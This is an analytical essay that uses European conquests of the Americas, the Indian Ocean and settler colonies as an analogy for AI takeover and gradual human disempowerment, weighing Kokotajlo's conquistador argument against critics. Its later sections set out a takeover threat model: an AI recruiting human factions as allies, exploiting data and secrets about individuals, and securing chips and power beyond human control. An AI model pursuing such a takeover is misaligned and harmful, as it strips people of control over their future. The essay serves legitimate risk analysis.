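# European colonization of indigenous peoples as an analogy for human disempowerment by AI

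## The conquests and the three ways they are compared with AI

Between about 1500 and 1900, Europeans took control of most of the Americas, Australia and New Zealand, and of a series of ports around the Indian Ocean. Indigenous peoples lost the power to govern themselves, within a few years in some places and over two centuries in others. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. They worry about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not want, and about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human societies against human wishes. Colonization interests them because whole societies lost control to newcomers who were at first very few.

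They call that loss disempowerment, meaning that a group loses its ability to shape its own future, whether or not its members survive. Conquered peoples often survived but lost power. Well over a million Mexicans still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztec capital, but they have had no sovereign state of their own since the sixteenth century.

### The history in outline

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 conquistadors, as the leaders and members of the Spanish and Portuguese expeditions of conquest are usually called. He was acting without permission, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him. The island city of Tenochtitlan, which lay inland, had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. They were the Mexica, who led the alliance that later writers named the Aztec empire. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took its ruler hostage, and lost much of his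 army when the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who says he is not a historian, puts the force that returned in May 1521 at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Tenochtitlan fell that August.

What the people of central Mexico lost depended on what they had held before. The Mexica lost an empire. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* describes how tribute and trade had drawn wealth to the capital, with few soldiers stationed in the provinces. Subject towns had therefore run many of their own affairs while paying outsiders. This continued for some time under Spain, which relied on indirect rule, governing conquered peoples through their own rulers and their existing taxes and labour duties. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica who fought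 beside Cortés, did better. According to the forum post *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, they got somewhat better jobs, exemptions from tribute, the right to bear arms and permission to keep their original names. They did not get independence. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and ended up ruling them too.

The conquest of Peru took longer. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an Inca civil war and an epidemic, and seized the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting he had promised would be peaceful. The Spaniards killed Atahualpa the next year and governed through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, the capital. The last Inca holdout fell in 1572. Castro-Klarén's *May We Not Perish* discusses a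 huge "letter" that gives an idea of what disempowerment meant to someone born near the top of Inca society. Huaman Poma de Ayala, an elderly Inca nobleman, wrote it to the king of Spain, probably between 1583 and 1613. It describes the rise and fall of his people's civilization and sets out a plan for reviving it, but all he could do with that plan was petition a foreign king. A German librarian came across the letter in 1908.

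The Portuguese had a narrower aim in the Indian Ocean. Under a plan of 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque set out to capture the ports that controlled the sea routes and to shut out other traders, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo counts the plan as complete by 1513, although the assault on Aden failed that year and the Portuguese did not firmly control Hormuz until 1515. Rulers along the coast lost harbours, tolls and free passage at sea. The large inland states continued to govern themselves, so "disempowered" fits this case less well than any of the others.

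North America, Australia and New Zealand became settler colonies, where newcomers take the land and become the majority instead of living off local labour. English colonists founded Jamestown in 1607. For generations afterwards, native nations such as the Iroquois confederacy traded, fought and made treaties as independent powers, and in 1700 there was little reason to call them disempowered. They lost power as the settler population grew. After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, the United States forced tens of thousands of people out of the Southeast, and by 1890 its army had ended armed resistance on the plains. The survivors were small minorities living mostly on reservations, under laws made by others.

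Britain landed its first convicts and their guards at Sydney in January 1788. It signed no treaty with the Aboriginal peoples and treated the continent as the Crown's to grant, so Aboriginal people lost their land with no recognised standing to contest the loss. Later, government boards decided where many of them could live and work, and officials took children from their families. Australia's High Court did not accept until 1992 that native title to land could have survived British settlement.

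British rule in New Zealand began with the Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the Crown signed in 1840. Its English text transferred sovereignty to the Crown, while its Māori text promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. Within twenty years settlers outnumbered Māori, and they then acquired most of the land through war, confiscation and purchase. In the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga describes the further loss of language. Whaanga writes that a people that loses its language loses access to its own culture and history, and ultimately loses its power.

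### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy carries a conclusion from a case people know to one they do not. The known case might be the fall of Tenochtitlan, and the new case a world with very capable AI. Written out, the argument runs:

1. In the known case, features A, B and C went together with outcome O.
2. The new case also has A, B and C.
3. So the new case could end in O, or probably will.

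The analogy is only strong if the features AI shares with the conquerors include whatever caused the conquests, not just features that accompanied them. Cortés's men were outnumbered, carried steel swords and wore beards. Nobody thinks the beards mattered, and adding more resemblances like that would not strengthen the argument. If smallpox was the main cause of the conquest of Mexico, then an AI with no counterpart to smallpox is not in Cortés's position, however cunning it is.

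In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse called the features two cases share the positive analogy, the features on which they differ the negative analogy, and the features not yet known to be either the neutral analogy. The neutral analogy between colonization and AI takeover is large because nobody has seen an AI takeover. But some differences are already clear. People build and train AI systems and run them on machines they own, whereas the Mexica had no comparable role in creating Cortés's expedition.

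Comparing the conquests is one way to find out which features explain the Europeans' success. Kokotajlo points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso, which counts against the idea that Europeans could win only where disease had struck first. But Afonso took ports, while Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires, and these outcomes may have had different causes. The Portuguese case therefore cannot by itself show that Mexico would have fallen without smallpox.

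The evidence needed also depends on how strong the conclusion is. One sound example is enough to show that a small force *can* overthrow a large society. Showing that AI systems are *likely* to do it requires evidence that the causes will be present again and that nothing will block them, which a few famous victories cannot provide.

### Conquest, contact and marginalisation

Writers on AI draw at least three different conclusions from this history, and each depends on a different part of it.

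Kokotajlo is interested in conquest by a small force. Conquistadors such as Cortés and Pizarro had better technology and strategy than their opponents, but not enormously better, and Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover would not require godlike powers either. In the conversation *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that a takeover "would mostly not be military".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same episode in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", opens with an Aztec warrior whose friend doubts that a single boatload of men could win. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on technology than Kokotajlo does. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists among the chapter's topics how long a superintelligence would need to develop a decisive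 technological advantage. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require such an advantage, so the objection that AI is unlikely to invent vastly superior weapons soon may work against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, but not against his.

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, worries most about a different danger, that machines may reach their goals in ways they cannot explain in human terms, until societies can no longer interpret the world they live in. He recalls hearing a conference speaker describe a program that had taught itself the board game Go, and wondering whether human history might "go the way of the Incas", who met a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. The comparison does not involve battle. *Genesis* (2024), which Kissinger wrote with the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, also compares AI to the conquistadors,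 saying that its arrival on humanity's shores sets off "whispers both of excitement and of mistrust".

In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, the lawyer and ethicist Francisco Lobo quotes that line and builds on it. He thinks humanity is as exposed as the Aztecs or the Māori were on the eve of first contact, because one side will know far more than the other. He also notes that, unlike those peoples, humans are making the newcomer themselves, out of their own data. He compares them to the travelling showmen in Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, who demonstrate magnets and telescopes to villagers but have only a basic grasp of how these work. Two of Lobo's historical parallels do not depend on ignorance. Some native people worked with colonisers for their own gain, and Lobo expects unscrupulous humans to use AI against others in the same way. He adds that even a well-meaning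 AI might do harm, as boarding schools in Canada and Australia did when they set out to replace native children's cultures with a Western education.

The history gives little support to the idea that indigenous peoples lost because they did not understand the Europeans. Kokotajlo observes that the Incas decided quite early that the Spaniards were ordinary men, and he reports a consensus among historians that most Aztecs never seriously believed the Spaniards were gods. A more ordinary misjudgement did hurt the Incas, who did not expect Pizarro to kidnap an emperor in the middle of his own army. The Māori case is even harder to reconcile with Kissinger and Lobo's view, because Māori lost most of their land after 1840, when they already knew Europeans well. James Cook had reached New Zealand in 1769, and by 1840 Māori had been trading with Europeans for decades, many owned muskets and a good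 number could read.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similarly slow loss of influence, as AI gradually replaces humans in the economy, culture and government without any seizure of power. It uses "disempowered" to mean unable "to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which would also fairly describe reservation life in 1890. The paper bases its argument on how far modern institutions depend on human labour and thought, and does not itself make the colonial comparison. The comparison best fits the settler colonies, if it fits at all, because newcomers brought their own workers and had less and less need of the people already living there. It fits Mexico and Peru poorly, because Spain needed native labour for as long as it ruled them.

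### The claim that AI companies are colonisers

A separate body of work uses the same vocabulary to argue that AI companies are the colonisers, that they are colonising now, and that the losers are often the peoples who were colonised before. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe historical colonialism as the taking of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of social structures, and they find that its patterns of power survive in the AI industry. They point to low-paid workers in former colonies who label training data, and to Cambridge Analytica, which tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, where data protection was weaker than in Britain. They also warn that such theories can reduce people's varied experiences to "West and the rest". Karen Hao, in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world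 order*, acknowledges that the industry doesn't seize land as the conquistadors did or rely on mass slavery, but argues that it still enriches the powerful at the expense of the poor. Couldry and Mejias (2026), in *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, renew the argument, focusing on data extraction and corporate power. Wertheim (2026), in *Who says ‘we’ white man?*, objects to talk of aligning AI with "our" values, as if humanity were a single "we". Her example is a US auction of exploration rights to 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa, which might supply minerals for the technology industry. An American official spoke of waters "we've stewarded", while an islander spoke of "our ocean" going to the highest bidder. These arguments don't address whether an AI could take power from everyone, and someone can accept both claims or only one. But Wertheim's objection also applies to comparisons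 between the conquests and an AI takeover, since "the Aztecs" weren't a single "we" either, and most of the army that took Tenochtitlan came from Mexico.

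## How small European forces defeated large empires

Kokotajlo's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso defeated societies thousands of times larger than their own forces.
2. They had better technology and more experience of strategy and diplomacy than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly so.
3. That edge was enough because it won them local allies, who did most of the fighting.
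4. An AI could have an edge of about the same size over the people around it.
5. So an AI could take over without ever being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

He was answering researchers who thought that whoever takes over the world must first outmatch everyone else combined, either by starting out as something like a great power or by growing much faster than the rest for a while. In one version, which he calls "the China argument", an AI that merely outdoes the best human would have no chance of taking over the world, because China is far more capable than any single person and still can't do it.

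*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* argues that a conqueror has to persuade people to obey, partly by winning battles and partly by becoming a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to settle on it too. Someone who hates the current ruler but is afraid to rebel alone can join the newcomer, and each victory brings allies for the next fight. This kind of growth is fast, since going from 500 men to 100,000 takes fewer than eight doublings. A commenter on the talk concluded that once an advantage is large enough to start the process, the extent of the conquest depends more on how many people there are to absorb than on the size of the advantage. Another asked why, then, nobody has ever conquered the whole world. Kokotajlo replied that empires get harder to hold together as they grow, because messages have to travel further and the members have less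 to fear from outsiders.

Cortés seems to have gained indigenous allies in Mexico partly by force, and he lost many of them for a time after a setback. The Tlaxcalans fought him before they joined him. The historian Camilla Townsend, in Townsend (2003), *Burying the White Gods*, thinks he brought them to his side by burning more than ten of their villages, one of which had over three thousand houses. After the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan, he did the same to other towns, while the Mexica could offer loyal towns only a year's relief from tribute. During the siege of 1521, the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many of Cortés's allies went home. To explain why they returned, Townsend points to Cortés's own letter, which reports a ship arriving with powder and crossbows and, in the next sentence, the surrounding towns coming back to his side. The usual explanation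 is instead that native priests had promised a victory within eight days and it did not come.

### Steel, horses and ships

Townsend gives technology more weight than Kokotajlo does. She argues that the Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground. Their crossbows and guns could pierce cotton armour from a distance, and a few horsemen with lances could break up a crowd. Native archers shot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows mostly failed against metal armour. Cortés was several weeks into the campaign of 1521 when he mourned the first of his men to die. For Peru, Diamond (1997) considers steel swords, lances, helmets and mail far more important than guns, since Pizarro had only a dozen harquebuses, an early handgun that was slow to load. The military historian John Guilmartin also gives Spanish weapons much of the credit there.

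The Spaniards' advantage shrank on difficult terrain. When they fled Tenochtitlan along its causeways in 1520, between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. Two ambushes in gorges each killed more than forty Spaniards. Horses were also of little use against a city in a lake, so Cortés had a shipbuilder in his company make brigantines, which he called the key to the war. These small sailing ships could run down canoes.

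The Mexica adapted quickly. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags so that gunners couldn't aim, and lured two of the brigantines into shallow water. When they captured a cannon, they had no powder for it, so they sank it in the lake. Some Incas got further. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of recent books on the conquests, Dyck (2024) notes that some Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

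The historian Matthew Restall is the best-known sceptic about weapons. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he allows that weapons mattered, but in a passage that SuperSummary quotes he calls the claim that they explain everything "a modern manifestation of the old superiority myth". He explains the conquest by a combination of five factors, starting with epidemic disease. Among the weapons, he credits the long steel sword rather than the gun or the horse, and the reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thought he underrated the others. Townsend's view is closer to his than it looks. She insists that a gap in technology does not imply a gap in intelligence, and she accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been crushed without allies. She disagrees with him about what held the alliance together, which she thinks was Spanish technology,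 above all the ships that kept bringing more of it.

If Townsend is right, the Spanish advantage was larger than Kokotajlo's argument allows. Kokotajlo replies in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour because it was more comfortable and almost as good, that their guns took two minutes to reload, and that the Spaniards were nearly wiped out several times. All of this is compatible with Townsend's account, in which the Spaniards won easily on open ground but were in serious trouble elsewhere.

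The supply ships are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, and infers that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy. But those warriors would also have lacked ships. Seven vessels with men and supplies reached Cortés in mid-1520, and three more in early 1521. The thought experiment removes both the Spanish commanders and their supply line, so we can't use it to tell which of the two mattered.

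### Cunning or experience

Restall also counts it as a myth that the Aztecs lost to "sheer cunning", according to ICT's account of his book. Kokotajlo uses the word "cunning" too, but he mostly means experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been raiding and building forts along the African coast for generations. Pizarro talked to Cortés before leaving for Peru, whereas the Incas had apparently heard nothing of what happened in Mexico.

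This version is better supported, although the Mexica knew a good deal about the Spaniards in front of them. According to Townsend, their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched from 1517, sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and received messengers constantly as Cortés marched inland. But he didn't know where these people came from or how many more there were. He asked priests and sages to search their libraries, and they found nothing. By contrast, in July 1520, more than a year before Tenochtitlan fell, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels.

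Restall and Townsend disagree about why Moctezuma let Cortés into his capital. Restall treats the decision as a "monumental miscalculation", as Eakin (2018) puts it in *Book Review*. Townsend thinks Moctezuma had little choice, because his subjects put up with Mexica rule in return for peace, and a bloody battle outside the capital, even one he won, might have set off revolts across the empire. On her reading, he understood Spanish strength quite well, and Cortés exploited a political weakness.

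### Whose war it was

When Cortés reviewed his men on 28 April 1521, he counted about 900: 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. Kokotajlo rounds this to 1,000 and estimates that they fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defending warriors. On those estimates, Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the attacking army. The attackers may have outnumbered the defenders by more than two to one or been outnumbered nearly four to one, and quite possibly the sides were about even. Such odds are ordinary for a siege. The familiar figure of a few hundred men against an empire of millions leaves out the native allies, who made up almost all of the winning side.

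In Restall's account, the conquest was "in many respects a civil war between natives", as Publishers Weekly put it in its review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. He has since criticised his own phrase "native allies" as too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders often sought the alliance themselves. Dyck says it is misleading to ask the old question of how so few Spaniards beat such large empires, and reports that the historian Stefan Rinke sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among Mesoamericans. *Indian Conquistadors* (2007), a collection of essays edited by Laura Matthew and Michel Oudijk, covers the later campaigns of native soldiers, who fought as far away as Guatemala as conquerors in their own right.

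Peru was similar. Atahualpa had only just defeated his brother Huascar when Pizarro seized him at Cajamarca, and many of Huascar's supporters were ready to work with the Spaniards who had captured Atahualpa. Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, complains that popular books, especially Diamond's, treat the ambush as a world-changing battle, while more careful historians saw it as one important moment in a long conquest. The Incas were themselves a small minority in their empire. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, puts the ethnic Incas at about 100,000 in a population of eight to ten million, or roughly 1%. Pizarro therefore took over a system in which a tiny group already governed millions.

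All this supports Kokotajlo's claim that allies were decisive, but it makes the first step of his argument look less surprising. It also raises the question of why Tlaxcala didn't end up ruling Mexico if the war was largely its own. Tlaxcala's leaders thought they were using the Spaniards, and in 1521 they had good reason to think so, since Tlaxcala supplied most of the men. But the Spaniards could bring in more people, horses and weapons from overseas and the Tlaxcalans couldn't, so the balance of power shifted towards the Spaniards over time.

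### Smallpox

The main objection to Kokotajlo's post was that the conquests succeeded mostly because of epidemics. Matthew Barnett, whose criticism Kokotajlo acknowledges in the post, made this argument and added that even a technologically primitive tribe might have succeeded with the right immunity. He pointed to Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases and Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century, after quinine had given them some protection from malaria.

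Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without any epidemic, and that even a terrible one changes the odds less than it seems to. If disease killed 90% of a society 10,000 times the size of the invading force, the survivors would still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to one, and their defeat would be nearly as surprising. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps less than 10% of its power, because commanders die, harvests rot in the fields, and the survivors may be unable to organise anything. By this reasoning, the state the Spaniards defeated had already collapsed.

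The 90% death toll that both sides cite built up over many decades and several epidemics. By 1521, the first outbreak in central Mexico had killed perhaps half the population or less. This weakens Barnett's version, but Kokotajlo's arithmetic is also flawed because it compares the Spaniards alone with the whole empire. Halving the enemy hardly matters at 10,000 to one, but when two coalitions of similar size are fighting over a city, disease matters a great deal if it hits one of them harder. Whether it did is uncertain. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war, since it weakened Cortés's native allies as well as the Mexica. It killed few Spaniards, though, which may have helped them take charge of the coalition. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac and probably his heir before Pizarro arrived, and the war between Atahualpa and Huascar followed.

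In 2020 Kokotajlo tested himself by writing down forecasts before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century histories of the two conquests, and scoring them afterwards. These are some of them:

| Forecast | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies | 80% | Right |
| Cortés had a better than 10% chance even without disease | 80% | Right |
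| The Mexica knew less about Spanish arms and tactics than the Spaniards knew about theirs | 80% | Right |
| The Mexica were at some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Pizarro based his plan on Cortés's experience | 90% | Right |
| Prescott would show disease helping the Spaniards keep control later | 60% | Probably wrong |

He had added a caveat to his post that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three histories. In a 2021 review of the post, he wrote that the objection about disease seemed to have been "pretty wrong".

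The exercise is more honest than most arguments from history, but it settles less than he thinks. He judged his own answers, the questions were loosely worded, and the result was unclear for the forecast about cunning, which matters most to his explanation. He also relied heavily on Prescott, who put a few great Spaniards at the centre of his histories, an approach scholars have spent decades trying to get away from.

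Kokotajlo thought Cortés could have won without disease partly because he had already ruled Mexico for months, through a captive Moctezuma, before smallpox arrived in 1520. This relies on Cortés's claim that he seized Moctezuma within about a week of entering the city in November 1519. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest came around April 1520, when Pánfilo de Narváez landed with the force sent after Cortés. Cortés sent no word of the capture during the intervening months, though he had men who could build ships. One of his captains recalled that nobody could go a musket shot from their quarters without permission, which suggests they did not control the city. Cortés also had a legal motive to lie. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or fell in a just war, so an early surrender by Moctezuma would make the later uprising treason.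 Restall also rejects the early captivity in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018).

If they are right, Cortés spent most of the winter as a guest, and his attempt to rule through a hostage lasted only a couple of months before ending in his worst defeat of the war. He still had the Tlaxcalan alliance before the epidemic, which remains good evidence for Kokotajlo's view. But he took Tenochtitlan after both the smallpox and the new ships, so we can't separate their effects.

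### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the possibility that he picked only successful expeditions, arguing that the conquistadors didn't have many failures. When a listener to his talk asked about failed expeditions, he guessed there had been six to twelve, mostly parties that found little and starved.

Some expeditions failed, and some of those failures test his explanation. Maya fighters drove off Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition to Yucatán in 1517, and he died of his wounds. Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four eventually reached Mexico. The most interesting case is Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca. He landed in Florida in 1539 with horses, steel weapons and more than 600 men, and he seized local chiefs just as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa. He won battles, and Townsend lists his fighting in Alabama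 among the European victories. But he died in 1542 without conquering anything, and only about half his men got out. He had the technology and the experience, but he didn't find an empire with a capital to take, stores to live on and a tribute system to inherit. The Maya, divided among many small states, held out far longer than the Mexica or the Incas, and their last independent kingdom fell only in 1697.

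The Portuguese did fight a large state at sea, but Chinese fleets defeated them at Tunmen, near present-day Hong Kong, in 1521 and again nearby the following year. The Portuguese later settled at Macau with Chinese permission.

Kokotajlo notes that some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Afonso relied on allies, including Timoji, a Hindu sea captain who encouraged the attack on Goa and joined it. He lost Goa within months and had to retake it. His plan suited the region. Merchants sailed with the monsoon winds, so their routes and seasons were predictable, and a fleet with a few harbours could tax or block a great deal of trade. But J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese held ports and sea lanes partly because Asia's great land empires cared little about either, and that the Portuguese usually deferred to those empires on land.

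The Spanish advantage was most effective against a centralised empire with many resentful subjects. Europeans did much worse against scattered peoples and against a large state that could bring its full strength to the coast.

### What carries over to AI

Kokotajlo imagines a looser parallel, in which a human faction with AI advisers defeats factions without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers. He thinks new physical weapons might not be necessary if software could improve drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and propaganda. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, took up the comparison in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He stressed that locals did most of the work of overthrowing the Aztecs and gradually lost their independence afterwards. He thinks human factions pursuing their own ends could do the same for an AI, and that an AI able to make each ally much stronger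 would need fewer allies.

The history best supports the claim that a newcomer doesn't have to be stronger than everyone if enough people would rather use it against their rivals than unite against it. The inference from the conquistadors' advantage to an AI's is weaker. Kokotajlo concedes that no AI would have experience of taking over the world and suggests that superior intelligence might make up for this, but nothing in the sixteenth century tests whether it could.

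An AI would start out knowing more about the people it might displace than Cortés did. He arrived with rumours of a rich empire and needed interpreters to learn who hated whom. An AI would already have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, and Shulman adds that it could have far more data about the individuals it was bargaining with, including their secrets. But people today have the advantage of knowing about Cortés, whom the Incas had never heard of.

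The AI is in a worse position than Cortés on control, because the people who make it can also test it and watch what it does. Supply matters even more if Townsend is right about the ships. Cortés could lose most of an army and get another because the Mexica couldn't stop ships from arriving. An AI that depends on chips, electricity and data centres controlled by humans is more like Cortés would have been if Moctezuma had owned his ships. It would need to secure its own supplies, or find humans willing to provide them, before it could survive a defeat like the one in 1520.

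An AI might attack before it was ready, and lose, if it feared that a stronger rival would soon seize control. Cortés took an early risk partly because another Spaniard could have reached Mexico first, and several AI systems with competing aims might face the same pressure. Rivalry among the Spaniards also gave the Mexica a chance to defeat them. The Mexica rose up after Narváez's arrival showed them that the newcomers were divided, and they nearly destroyed Cortés's force. Townsend thinks that even if they had succeeded, another expedition would have followed and eventually won. Similarly, defeating the first AI to try would help humans little unless they could also stop the next one.

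## Why the loss of power lasted

A quick victory doesn't explain why Spain held central Mexico for three hundred years and the Mexica never got their state back. Alexander also won quickly, but his empire broke up soon after his death. In 2020 Kokotajlo argued about the problem with Dominik Lukeš, who publishes essays on language and history as *Hacking Metaphors, Frames and Other Ideas*. Lukeš objected to the word "conquered" because Europeans controlled much less than it suggests, even after Cortés and Pizarro had won. In 1800 no single power ruled most of the Americas, and nobody expected the world to look as it did by 1890. His reading list, *So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019), quotes Restall making a similar point, that native communities lost their autonomy slowly as the non-native population grew.

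Kokotajlo replied that it didn't matter how slowly the invaders gained control. In his view, invaders have conquered a people once it has no realistic opportunity to expel them, even if the worst harm comes a century later. He cared about this point of no return because he wanted to know how long people would have to react to unsafe AI systems before those systems had too much political, social and military power for anyone to remove them. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if the Spaniards stayed because too few people wanted them gone, rather than because nobody could remove them.

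Lukeš and Kokotajlo could both be right, since Lukeš was talking about how much Europeans controlled and Kokotajlo about whether anyone could still expel them. Nobody can observe a point of no return directly, so the best evidence is what happened when people later tried to expel the colonisers. If nobody tried, we have little evidence about whether they could have succeeded.

### When the point of no return came

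After 1521, the Mexica of central Mexico had no chance of regaining power on their own. If the Tlaxcalans and other former enemies had joined them, they could probably have driven out the few thousand Spaniards living there in the 1520s, but no such alliance formed. When peoples to the north-west rebelled in the Mixtón War of 1540 to 1542, the Spanish viceroy marched against them with tens of thousands of native soldiers, some of them Mexica.

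Indirect rule helps explain why the loss of power lasted. In the discussion of *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, one commenter doubted that ruling through local elites, whose languages the Spaniards at first didn't speak, could pay for itself. Another answered that Spain spent very little on America and took out enough wealth within a generation to push up prices in Europe. The historian James Lockhart studied wills, land papers and town records written in Nahuatl. He found in *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) that the local states of central Mexico survived for generations as largely self-governing towns. Their leaders had offices and land to lose in a revolt, and they could take grievances to a Spanish court instead. So Kokotajlo's exception partly applies, because many of the people whose help a revolt would have needed had reasons not to give it.

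Elsewhere the point of no return came much later, and may not have come by the time people rebelled. In 1680 the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico killed about 400 colonists and drove out the rest for twelve years. The last Maya kingdom, the Itza, held out until 1697, although Cortés had passed through its territory in 1525. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed a Spanish governor in 1598 and destroyed or emptied every Spanish town south of the Biobío river within about six years. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche kept their independence until the Chilean army occupied their country between 1861 and 1883.

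In *The Comanche Empire* (2008), the historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues that the Comanches dominated the southern plains from about 1750 to 1850, and that Spanish and later Mexican settlements supplied them with horses, captives and gifts in exchange for peace. Some historians doubt that a people with so little central government should be called an empire, but few now describe the Comanches as an obstacle that Europeans steadily cleared away. Drought, disease and the loss of the bison broke their power before the last bands surrendered to the US Army in 1875.

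Kokotajlo imagined someone in the Americas in 1492 wondering whether the conquest would be slow enough for people to study the invaders, adopt their technology and unite against them. He thought it was too fast, which is right about the Mexica and the Incas. The Mapuche and the Comanches had well over a century and became superb cavalry on horses descended from Spanish ones, but they still lost, because extra time is useful only if the other side isn't growing faster.

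### Technology or numbers

Weapons and settlers arrived together in the nineteenth century, so we can't tell from the defeats of the Mapuche and the Comanches which mattered more. Chile brought repeating rifles, telegraph lines and railways into Mapuche country, and colonists came with them. Hämäläinen estimates that there were about 40,000 Comanches at their height, while Texas alone had more than 800,000 people by 1870.

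A technological lead was not enough to keep Britain in power in India. The East India Company began to rule large parts of India after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and Britain left in 1947, when its lead was probably larger than when it arrived. But the 1901 census found only about 170,000 Europeans among nearly 300 million people, and Indians made up most of the army, the police and the civil administration. After a naval mutiny in 1946, British officials could no longer count on these Indian soldiers and officials. Britain had a similar technological lead in Australia, but there its settlers became the majority, and Aboriginal peoples have not regained independence. Settlers also lost control in other places where they remained a minority. Algeria had about a million European settlers, roughly a tenth of its population, and most of them left when it became independent in 1962. White South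 Africans, also a minority, gave up their monopoly on power in 1994.

Large populations alone did not restore Indigenous peoples' former power. Indigenous people were still about 60% of Mexico's population when it broke with Spain in 1821, but Spanish-speaking elites took over the new state. Benito Juárez, a Zapotec, became president in 1858, but the liberal reforms of his time broke up much of the land that Indigenous villages held in common. Bolivia, which had an Indigenous majority, first elected a president who identified as Indigenous, Evo Morales, in 2005. In India, power passed at independence to a new national state rather than back to the Mughal and Maratha rulers whom the British had displaced.

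A technological lead helped colonisers win and hold territory, but their rule tended to become permanent where they also outnumbered the people they had defeated. Elsewhere, the conquered could still regain power, sometimes after centuries.

### Why the population collapsed

Settlers became majorities partly because so many Indigenous people died. To estimate how many, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, collected 119 published estimates of the population of seven regions around 1492. These estimates were based on evidence such as tribute lists, army sizes and the remains of houses, and the researchers did not rank them by quality. They added up every possible combination of one estimate per region, which produced about 2 × 10²⁸ totals. The median was 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fell between 44.8 and 78.2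 million. That range reflects how much scholars disagree, so it would not reveal an error that many of them shared.

The figure for 1600 is weaker because Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates for the early 1600s, too few for the same method. They instead used the median of published totals for the whole hemisphere, which was six million. That gives a loss of (60.5 − 6) / 60.5, or about 90%. Their range of 87% to 92% comes almost entirely from varying the figure for 1492. Later population estimates are as high as 14.4 million, which would make the loss about 76%.

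More epidemics followed the smallpox of 1520. An outbreak in Mexico in the 1540s may have killed 80% of the people it reached, and Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases. If each killed 30% of the people still alive, about 6% of the original population would remain (0.7⁸). Central Mexico's population reached its lowest point around 1650, at perhaps 1.5 million. Most of the deaths therefore came after the Spaniards had won, so disease better explains why their rule lasted than how it began.

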